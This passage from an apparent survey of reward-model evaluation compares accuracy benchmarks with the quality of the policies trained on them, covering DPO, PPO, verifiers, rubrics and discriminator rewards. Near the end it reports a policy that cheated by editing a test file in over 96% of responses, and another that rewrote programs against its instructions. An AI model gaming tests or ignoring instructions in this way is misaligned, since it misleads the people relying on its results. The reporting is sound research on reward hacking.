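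The paper's summary describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so much of the difference comes from some very long preferred responses. Reward models often favour longer responses, which should have helped them here, so their low scores are more surprising. Some of the rejected responses also had faults that weren't a matter of taste. Rejected responses scored an average of 1.6 in English and 1.1 in Chinese, and under the guidelines, a score of 1 is for writing with awkward word choice, a rigid template or even the wrong language. A reward model that does no better than guessing on these pairs is therefore missing more than subtle differences in style.

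LitBench, a test from 2025, instead labels creative writing using Reddit upvotes, which are free to collect and come from ordinary readers. *Beyond Correctness* objects that popularity and timing also affect upvotes. A story posted early in a discussion will probably get more of them than a better one posted late. Trained annotators avoid this problem, but the 11 people who scored WritingPreferenceBench had all spent eight hours learning one set of standards, so they may not choose the same poem as the person who asked for it.

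Despite its faults, the test adds something that PPE and DailyBench can't, because spotting mistakes does little to help a reward model score well on it. Skill at finding correct answers doesn't seem to carry over well to judging writing. DeepSeek-R1 scores 78.8% on JudgeBench in Liu and colleagues' results, but 49.3% on the English writing pairs and 52.0% on the Chinese ones. Strong general ability doesn't rule out good judgment of writing, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7% on the English pairs and 62.7% on the Chinese ones.

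Two of the ordinary reward models can be compared in the same way. On PPE's correctness part, RM-Mistral-7B scores 56.4%, the third-lowest of the 24 older models, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 60.3%. On the English writing pairs, RM-Mistral-7B does better, with 62.6% against 53.1% for the Skywork model. A developer who needed a reward model for short stories in English and chose between these two by correctness accuracy would have picked the one that scores lower on the writing pairs. Two models can't establish a trend, though, and nobody has published WritingPreferenceBench results for the V2 series compared here, whose shared recipe might have done better.

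## Does the score predict how a trained model turns out?

Developers build reward models to get better policies, so the most direct way to judge one is to train a policy with it and have people vote on the results. Few researchers have done this, because every reward model needs its own training run and its own set of votes. The existing experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy on questions with known answers predicts the outcome well if the model only has to pick the best of several answers to a checkable question. Accuracy is a much weaker predictor when the model's scores are used to train a policy, especially for open-ended requests.

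### Nine reward models, nine policies

Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the same way, except that each used a different reward model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which is simpler than the RLHF described so far because the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs instead of writing new responses during training.

The experiment started with 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from visitors to Chatbot Arena and 1,000 from MMLU-Pro and MATH. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model scored all 128,000. Each prompt's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn place in the ranking became the rejected one. The random draw was the same for all nine reward models.

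DPO then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. For each response, let u be the natural logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability before training. The penalty for a pair is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1\,(u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry penalty with 0.1u in place of a reward model's score. Before training, both values of u are zero and the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen response has become three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the two values differ by ln 6, or 1.79, and the penalty falls to 0.61. The reward model's scores don't appear in the formula, so only its ranking of the responses affects the policy.

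Over six days in September 2024, Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models. The table shows each reward model's percentage accuracy on PPE and the Arena score of the policy trained with it.

| Reward model | All correctness pairs | Maths pairs | Code pairs | Human votes | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 79 | 68 | 66.6 | 1216 |
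| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 71 | 62 | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 73 | 44 | 62.1 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 68 | 74 | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 61 | 71 | 54 | 60.6 | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | – | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 70 | 52 | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 63 | 59 | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 70 | 58 | 61.0 | 1173 |
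| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 65 | 49 | 59.3 | 1172 |

If Arena scores follow the usual convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the best of these policies would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. The best of the nine brought an 8-billion-parameter model to within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228.

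Correctness accuracy can be very misleading, as the two InternLM2 reward models show. The 20B model did better on the correctness pairs overall and much better on code, but the policy trained with it scored 5 points below the original Llama model. The 7B model picked the working program less than half the time, yet its policy gained 26 points. The gap between the two policies is too large to be due to chance.

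The 7B model's poor result on code pairs may not have mattered much. Seven eighths of the training prompts came from Arena visitors, and on coding requests in PPE's human votes, this reward model matched the voters' choices 63.5% of the time, third among the nine. Its weakness seems to have been PPE's short textbook programs. It also ranked second among the nine on maths pairs.

### What the nine results can support

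Frick and colleagues conclude that accuracy on human votes predicts the Arena scores better than the correctness measures do, and that maths is the best predictor among the correctness domains. They report a correlation of 0.77 for PPE. The correlations below were newly calculated from their published tables, which round the correctness accuracies to two decimal places.

| Accuracy on | Correlation with the policy's Arena score |
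|---|---|
| Human votes | 0.71 |
| All correctness pairs, averaged over five benchmarks | 0.60 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.75 |
| College-level exams (MMLU-Pro) | 0.49 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 0.41 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.16 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.15 |

Human votes predict how a trained model turns out better than the correctness average does, though by this calculation maths alone does at least as well as the votes. None of these differences is secure, because there are only nine reward models. With so few, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.71 with one from about 0.1 to 0.9. Removing just one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation to 0.33 for correctness and 0.55 for votes.

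This comparison also gives human votes an advantage, because visitors to the same website supplied the test votes, most of the training prompts and the final verdicts. Several of the researchers behind PPE had also helped to build Athene, whose two reward models came first and second. The votes were blind, so this doesn't bias them, but the Athene models may suit Arena's voters for reasons that a general test wouldn't capture.

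Part of the advantage may come from style. Frick and colleagues recalculated the Arena scores with a correction for length and Markdown formatting. They report that the correlations for human votes fell slightly and those for correctness did not change. In the published tables, the correlation for human votes falls from 0.71 to 0.66 and the one for correctness from 0.60 to 0.58. This is consistent with style influencing some votes but not a verifier's labels, though the changes are tiny for a sample of nine.

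The best-of-K measures correlated less well with the results than accuracy did, perhaps because DPO trains on responses written in advance, which gives the policy less chance to exploit flaws in the reward model. A reward model's ability to rank chatbots was nearly useless as a predictor. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put 20 chatbots in almost the same order as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it matched only 56.6% of individual votes, and the policy trained with it didn't improve. Ranking chatbots averages over many responses, which can hide many wrong choices, but DPO trains on each choice separately.

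The correlation with how the trained models turned out rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues summarised a reward model's accuracy on human votes by a low score among its categories, such as coding or easy requests. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This is plausible, but they tried many summaries on the same nine results, and some would have done well by luck.

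Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. The researchers had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the scores varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. But people choosing among the top models on a leaderboard are also comparing a narrow range of scores, so a higher score may not help them pick the better reward model.

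### Picking answers and training policies

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models, though without human votes on the results. For best-of-N, they generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks using Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then measured the quality of the responses that each of 113 reward models selected. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2.

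Six of the seven benchmarks have checkable answers, covering school and competition maths, programming, facts, reasoning puzzles and precise instructions. The seventh, AlpacaEval 2, is open-ended and uses an LLM judge to compare responses to general requests. The 0.87 correlation therefore mostly means that reward models which find correct answers in one set of questions also find them in another. This is useful to know because RewardBench 2 uses different prompts from the benchmarks, but they test nearly the same skill. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

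Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models, and averaged each policy's results over nine benchmarks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores produced worse policies. But those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so a difference of almost 19 points had little effect on the policy.

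Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored high on RewardBench 2 but often failed to improve the policy, which came from the Tulu branch of the same family. Reward models also did badly when all their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

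A reward model and policy don't always need a shared lineage, since InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from a different family than Llama and still improved the Llama policy through DPO. A test based on human votes would not have solved the problem either. Across the 17 reward models, accuracy on PPE's votes and accuracy on its correctness pairs had a correlation of 0.93, so choosing by either score would have led to nearly the same models. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N well and PPO poorly.

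### Equal accuracy, different policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in a setting where they could measure everything. They are a different team from the one that studied misled evaluators. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated one model as the true human preference and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. Repeating this with each model as the truth gave 90 combinations.

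For each combination, they optimised one policy with the imperfect reward model and another with the true one, and compared the gains in true score:

$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \frac{\text{gain when optimising the imperfect score}}{\text{gain when optimising the true score}}$$

The share is the first policy's gain divided by the second's, so gains of 3 and 4 points give a share of 75%. Accuracy on RewardBench pairs correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different results.

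The results by subject are more relevant to questions with known answers. For best-of-N, accuracy on maths pairs predicted the gain on chat prompts about as well as accuracy on chat pairs did, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.53. For PPO, the correlation for maths fell to 0.19, compared with 0.44 for code and 0.35 for chat. Accuracy on safety pairs was the best predictor, at 0.61.

The reward models in this experiment differ mainly in how many labels were reversed, and bad labels damage every subject together, so correlations across subjects should be easy to find. Yet maths accuracy predicted surprisingly little. This may be partly because the maths pairs come from the first RewardBench, where a reward model can pick the right solution by recognising that a person wrote it. That would also explain why maths accuracy didn't predict the PPO gain on maths prompts (0.15).

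To explain why accuracy should matter at all, Wen and colleagues treat the reward model's score as the true score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. When a response's score is higher by one point, its true quality is then higher by only a fraction d of a point on average. The paper works out the relation between d and the accuracy A numerically, but it has a simple form:

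$$d = \cos^2(\pi A)$$

At 70% accuracy, about 35% of an apparent gain is real. The real share rises to 65% at 80% accuracy and to 90% at 90% accuracy. If noise were the only factor, accuracy would fully determine the outcome.

In their experiments, the score didn't predict the outcome. When one reward model was treated as the truth, the true score hardly fell as best-of-N selected from more responses. When another was, the true score eventually fell for nearly every imperfect reward model, including some about as accurate as those in the first group. A real reward model's errors are not independent noise. Suppose two reward models each get 80% of pairs right, but the first makes scattered mistakes while the second gives high scores to any response that quotes invented statistics. Selection and training with the second model will favor such responses, which may have been rare in the test.

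How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the quality of the responses in each test pair. For PPO, accuracy predicted best when the better response was among the best available and the worse one was middling. For best-of-N, pairing a middling response with a poor one worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish more finely among good responses. Checkable pairs can't test this ability because only one response in each pair is correct.

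### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason, which is the size of the gaps between scores. In PPO and similar methods, the further a response scores above the policy's other responses, the more its probability increases. If all the responses get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

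Suppose a policy usually writes one of four responses to a prompt, with equal probability. Ordered from the worst response to the best, reward model C scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and reward model D scores them 0.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9. C gives very low scores only to nonsense that the policy never writes. C orders all six pairs correctly and D gets one wrong, but the variance of D's scores on the four responses is about 735 times as large.

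Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true score by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where V is the variance of the reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. With C instead of D, the guaranteed minimum is about nine times as long. In a simplified mathematical setting, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while one that gets almost every pair wrong is fast. This happens if the second gives a very high score to a single response that really is good. They stress that high accuracy isn't harmful in itself, and that some reward models teach well at almost any level of accuracy.

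The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model standing in for human preference. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses. A sixth ranked responses in the true order but with smaller gaps between their scores. All six used the same overall scale, so multiplying a model's scores could not raise its variance. After one pass through the training prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true score. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, and combining variance with accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation depends heavily on the sixth reward model, which the researchers had built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy.

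Accuracy mattered more with longer training. The policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner than the one trained on the true score, and sometimes their true score began to fall. The best choice of reward model may therefore depend on how long a developer trains.

The best choice of reward model also depends on the policy being trained. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest true gain varied from policy to policy. A test that gives each reward model a single score can't reflect this variation.

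Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so none of this applies to it, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. DPO also used only the order of the responses, so small gaps can't explain the InternLM2 results in PPE either.

A verifier's reward also has a variance. If the verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the policy solves a problem with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds. The policy can learn nothing more from the verifier on a problem it always solves, but a reward model can still score one correct response above another.

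### The limiting case: training with a verifier

A verifier with a correct answer key can be seen as a reward model that judges correctness perfectly and rewards nothing else. Training a policy with one shows how much rewarding correctness alone can improve it.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared this with preference training. They used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts at a time. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many subjects with reference answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models on the tests described so far.

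The first two columns of results below are benchmarks in maths and programming. The last two are open-ended benchmarks, scored by how often an LLM judge prefers the policy's response to one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for response length.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
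| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A model trained on maths with a verifier and a model trained on chat with a reward model differed by only three problems out of 500 on MATH500, but the chat-trained model scored 31.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. Ranking the two rewards by correctness accuracy would have put the verifier first, even though it produced the weaker model for open-ended requests. More checkable data didn't help. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

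The reward accounts for only part of that gap. On the same maths problems, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. The other 26.9 came from replacing maths problems with chat requests. Replies to a request for travel advice can differ in many more ways than correct solutions to a maths problem, which gives a reward model more to judge. On the questions from many subjects, the reward model added 12.7 points. A verifier's main limitation may be that it can't be used on the prompts where other preferences matter most.

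Training with the verifier raised the open-ended scores well above the base model's, but much of the rise can be explained by the model stopping more reliably, rather than by correctness carrying over to conversation. A quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard responses ran into the length limit, compared with 3% after maths training. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Maths training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

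### Can the open-ended scores be trusted?

The main judge of these policies was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, and no people judged them. LLM judges can favor the same kinds of answers as a reward model, so a policy trained to score well on the reward model might also score well with the judge without being more useful to anyone.

Yin and colleagues checked three of the policies with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave much lower scores but still ranked the chat-trained policy first. On AlpacaEval 2, that policy scored 21.9 and the maths-trained one 8.9. On Arena-Hard, the lead was 7.7 points, down from 15.2 with the first judge. Chat training's lead therefore doesn't depend on the choice between these judges, but its size does. A second language model is a weaker check than a group of people would be, because both judges may reward the same polish.

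Length is an obvious possible explanation for the chat-trained policy's higher Arena-Hard score. On AlpacaEval prompts, that policy typically wrote 729 tokens, while the policies trained with a verifier wrote about 440. Correcting the Arena-Hard scores for length and Markdown lowered the chat-trained policy from 79.4 to 77.0 and the maths-trained one from 64.2 to 62.8, so these two features explain little of the gap. The correction doesn't account for a confident tone or invented detail.

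The exact figure of 61.2 is also somewhat uncertain, because it comes from a single training run and the score was 45.1 two thirds of the way through. Even 45.1 is well above anything the verifier achieved, and the same comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base gave 63.6 against 35.6.

All the policies in these experiments are small by the standards of 2026. Yin and colleagues also limited responses during training to 3,072 tokens and didn't let the policies reason at length before answering. Leading models train with verifiers for far longer, and on difficult problems a verifier may have an advantage that this experiment was too short to reveal. On AIME, a competition for strong school students, maths training reached 14.3% and chat training 11.7%, which hints at such an advantage. With the 8B model, however, chat training did better, at 15.7% against 13.5%.

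### Why did chat training improve maths?

Only about 220 of the 5,000 chat prompts (4.4%) concerned mathematics or statistics, and the reward model never saw a reference answer. Yet the policy's score on MATH500 rose by 7.6 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognise correct answers and sound reasoning. The reward model did almost as well as the verifier on the maths prompts, which fits this explanation.

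Since 220 prompts seem too few to teach so much mathematics, the base model could probably already solve many of the problems, and training probably made it do so more reliably. When each model had 32 attempts per AIME problem, the base model solved 33.3% at least once, close to the 36.7% of the chat-trained policy and the 38.9% of the maths-trained one. Most of the maths gain also appeared early, as the MATH500 score reached 76.4 with only 1,000 chat prompts. Similarly, maths training raised the programming score by 24 points with almost no programming prompts.

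Yin and colleagues argue that the gains reflect better reasoning and not just tidier answers, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training, while formatting errors were rare throughout. But their count of reasoning errors includes responses that repeat themselves endlessly or only restate the problem. A base model that learns to finish its answers would improve on this measure without reasoning any better. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had less to learn about finishing its answers, gained only 3.6 points from chat training and 3.2 from maths training.

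If the maths gain depended on how well the reward model recognised correct answers, a more accurate reward model should have produced a larger gain. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat training with two smaller Skywork models. Liu and colleagues had already published those models' accuracies on PPE.

| Reward model | PPE correctness | PPE votes | Policy's MATH500 | Policy's AlpacaEval 2 | Policy's Arena-Hard |
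|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 72.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 54.0 | 80.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 74.7 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The largest reward model was 11 points better than the smallest at picking correct answers, but the policy it trained solved only three more of the 500 maths problems. That policy scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 and came last on Arena-Hard by a small margin. Three reward models with one training run each can't establish a rule, though the pattern resembles what Malik and colleagues found with PPO, where any reasonably good reward model led to much the same result. The three reward models came from the Llama or Qwen families and all trained a Qwen policy successfully, so training can succeed even when the reward model and policy come from different families. A developer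 choosing among the three for this policy would have learned little from how accurately they picked correct answers, and could have saved computing power by using the smallest.

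## Can checks be extended to open-ended qualities?

Developers can learn little about open-ended training from accuracy on questions with known answers, so checks for open-ended qualities would be useful. Suppose someone asks for a wedding toast for their sister, under 150 words, that mentions how the couple met in Lisbon. A program can count the words and search for "Lisbon", but it can't judge whether the toast is funny or affectionate, and the person probably cares most about those qualities.

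### Checking the parts that have an answer

Tests like IFEval rely on programs written in advance for a fixed list of constraints, but real users phrase their constraints however they like. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces RewardAgent, which writes new programs for each request. A language model reads the request, picks out the constraints that code can test and writes a short Python function for each. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. Each function returns 1 or 0, and the average is the response's instruction score.

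Another part of RewardAgent checks facts. It looks only at claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence from a search engine or from the language model's own memory, and gives each response a factuality score between 0 and 1. A router, also a language model, decides which checks a request needs. RewardAgent then adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

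Here x is the request, y is the response, A_x is the set of checks the router chose, and a_i is the result of each check. Peng and colleagues set λ and every w to 1.

Suppose a reward model gives a charming 180-word toast 0.9 and a plainer 140-word toast 0.6. Both mention Lisbon, but only the shorter one meets the length limit. Adding the fraction of constraints met to each score gives the long toast 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the short one 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the short toast wins. Equal weights are not neutral, though, because a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If its scores were ten times larger, it would rank the toasts in the same order, but the totals would be 9.5 and 7.0, and the long toast would win.

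With GPT-4o mini running the checks and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B as the reward model, RewardAgent averaged 72.5% accuracy on three sets of response pairs, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. The improvement seems to come from the checks, because accuracy on the three sets fell to between 55% and 59% when Peng and colleagues replaced both checks with a single overall score from the same language model. Adding access to a search engine lowered RewardAgent's average to 70.3%, perhaps because of irrelevant search results.

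Deciding what to check was a large part of the problem. A version of RewardAgent built on Llama 3 8B scored 52.9% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions when its router chose which checks to run, and 73.1% when the researchers bypassed the router and ran the factuality check every time.

All three sets of pairs were about facts or stated constraints, so the 72.5% is not evidence that RewardAgent is better at judging open-ended qualities. It has no check for what Peng and colleagues call soft constraints, such as style, so ArmoRM still scores the affection in the toast. Their training results show the same limit. They used each scorer to pick DPO pairs from a small policy's own responses. The policy trained on RewardAgent's pairs scored 65.7 on CELLO, a test of complex instructions, compared with 58.1 for the one trained on pairs picked by ArmoRM alone. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions,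 the scores were 55.3 and 51.6. On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge grades general conversation out of ten, they were 6.1 and 6.0.

Reference answers can extend checking a little further. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of tasks with maths and code at one end and creative writing at the other. In between are exam questions in many subjects, where a language model can compare a loosely worded response with an expert's answer. This comparison can show whether an essay on the causes of a war names the right causes, but not whether a pupil would enjoy reading it.

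One team trained a judge for creative writing, which has no reference answer. The judge writes its own principles, criticises two responses and scores both. In training, it received a reward of 1 if it scored the preferred response higher and −1 if it scored it lower. The team calls the resulting rewards verifiable, but they can verify only whether the judge agreed with a recorded preference. To train the policy, they picked one of its own drafts at random as a temporary reference and rewarded the drafts that beat it, though nobody has established that this reference is any good.

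### Questions that should produce no preference

The Ties set in RewardBench 2 has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." For each question, Malik and colleagues check whether the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two results.

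The table applies these conditions to three invented reward models. The margin is the difference between the lowest score given to a right answer and the highest score given to a wrong one.

| Response | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Green | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Violet | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
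| Margin between right and wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gap among right answers | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Model E meets both conditions and Model G meets neither. Model F would get full marks on an ordinary accuracy test, but a policy trained on its scores would gain 0.5 by switching from pink to violet and 3.0 by switching from violet to red. Training would therefore push the policy more strongly toward always saying "red" than away from wrong answers.

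Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score on RewardBench 2, got 81.2 on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, an LLM judge, got 90.6. Training data can greatly affect the Ties score. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. Combining the datasets helped Llama 3.1 8B much less, raising its score from 69.1 and 71.1 with the individual datasets to 76.4.

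Ties measures the size of an unwarranted preference but not its direction. Models A and B, the imaginary reward models with opposite preferences in warmth and length, would both pass on the four responses used to introduce them. Each has a margin of 8 between right and wrong answers and a gap of only 2 among the right ones.

The method also depends on questions for which people have no reason to prefer one right answer over another. Two toasts can both meet every constraint while only one makes the room laugh, and a reward model that scored them equally wouldn't help the asker choose between them. A tester writing a Ties question about toasts would already have to know which differences between toasts don't matter.

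### Splitting quality into items

A rubric breaks an overall judgement into separate questions. For the toast, an LLM judge might mark whether the response mentions Lisbon, stays under 150 words, tells a specific story about the sister and ends by asking guests to raise a glass. If m_i is 1 when the toast meets item i and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, m_i$$

One toast mentions Lisbon and tells a lovely story, but it runs to 180 words and ends abruptly. Another meets every rubric item except the story. With all weights at 1, the second toast wins by 3 to 2. If the story has a weight of 3, the first wins by 4 to 3. Two people could agree on every mark and still disagree about the winner because they weight the story differently. The rubric makes the weights explicit, but neither the rubric nor any fact about the toasts determines what they should be.

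The choice of items is just as hard to verify. Few people would think to write "does not mention the sister's first husband" until they had read a toast that mentioned him.

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that rubrics can make a judge worse. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B picked the right response 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% when it first wrote one for each request. Rubric-ARM-8B, a pair of models that other researchers had trained to write and apply rubrics, also did slightly better without rubrics (62.0% against 60.8%). With its own rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, gained less than half a point on RewardBench 2 and lost 1.7 points on the first RewardBench.

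Yue and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify a sample of the failures Qwen3-8B made when using rubrics. It attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. Both faults are likely when a model writes the rubric from the request alone, without seeing how the responses differ. The percentages depend on how accurately DeepSeek-V4-Flash classified the failures.

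The results by subject suggest when rubrics help. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the rubrics, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy hardly changed. Its accuracy on precise instructions rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, a difference of only about seven of the 60 prompts tested, while its accuracy on safety fell from 69.6% to 53.4%. An explicit constraint in a request can be used almost directly as a rubric item. But for a request for a homemade tattoo gun, the rubric could list what a good guide should contain, and a refusal would then fail every item even though the benchmark counts it as right.

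As a remedy, Yue and colleagues gave the judge written guidance for each subject, which a language model had developed from up to 100 labelled examples. The language model relied on the labels to improve the guidance. Qwen3-8B's average rose to 70.5%. Its safety accuracy rose to 93.3%, presumably because the examples showed when the benchmark expects a refusal.

In technical subjects, an answer key can supply those labels. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, gave a language model incorrect solutions to problems in coding, mathematics and chemical engineering, along with the correct answers, and had it list the errors responsible. The resulting rubrics have about 250 items per subject, and a judge marks a new solution wrong if any item applies. The rubrics improved the judge's accuracy at spotting wrong solutions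 by up to 11.6%. Researchers can use the answer key to find items that wrongly reject good solutions, but they have no comparable way to test an item about toasts.

Without such a key, a rubric can be wrong in a consistent direction. In an experiment from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote missing sections of well-regarded research papers at about the original length. The same two models then judged the sections. When asked only which section was better, they chose the model-written version over the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When given rubrics that a language model had generated for each paper, they chose the model-written version every time.

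These rubrics tended to list every claim, method and result that a section might mention. An introduction that crammed in the whole paper could meet every item, while an expert's introduction that saved the details for later lost marks. The experiment assumes that the published section is better, which is reasonable for good papers, but readers had not voted on it.

### Learning from what people wrote

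A developer can collect examples of good work instead of listing its qualities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combine such examples with a verifier in *Right in the Right Way*. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the examples from the policy's output, and keep retraining it as the policy changes. The reward is the verifier's score, 1 or 0, multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response came from the examples.

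Suppose three patches are written to fix the same bug. A small edit that passes the tests and has a 0.8 probability of looking human gets a reward of 0.8. A complete rewrite that passes but has only a 0.1 probability of looking human gets 0.1. An edit that fails the tests gets 0, however human it looks. Multiplying the test result by the probability avoids the problem of scale in RewardAgent's sum, because a high style score can't make up for failing the tests.

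This training raised the share of correct repairs on 500 buggy Python programs from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human edits. Training with the verifier alone produced similar accuracy, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions in its prompt not to.

The second signal can also compensate for a faulty verifier. In an arithmetic task where the policy could cheat by editing the test file, a policy trained with ordinary RLVR cheated in more than 96% of its responses. Adding the discriminator reduced cheating to about 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The examples in this task came from o4-mini rather than people, and a tenth of them also contained cheating.

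For short stories, the "verifier" was an LLM judge that compared each story with one written by a person. According to a different judge, the policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones.

The discriminator corrects such excesses, but its score isn't a measure of quality. For a given prompt, let ρ be how often a feature appears in the examples and π how often it appears in the policy's output. An ideal discriminator gives

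$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

A reward model might detect only whether a story is ominous. With ρ at 10% and π at 50%, an ominous story then scores 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and any other story scores about 0.64. Once the policy writes ominous stories only 10% of the time, every story scores 0.5. The same ominous story now scores three times as high, and both before and after the change, a superb ominous story scores the same as a dull one.

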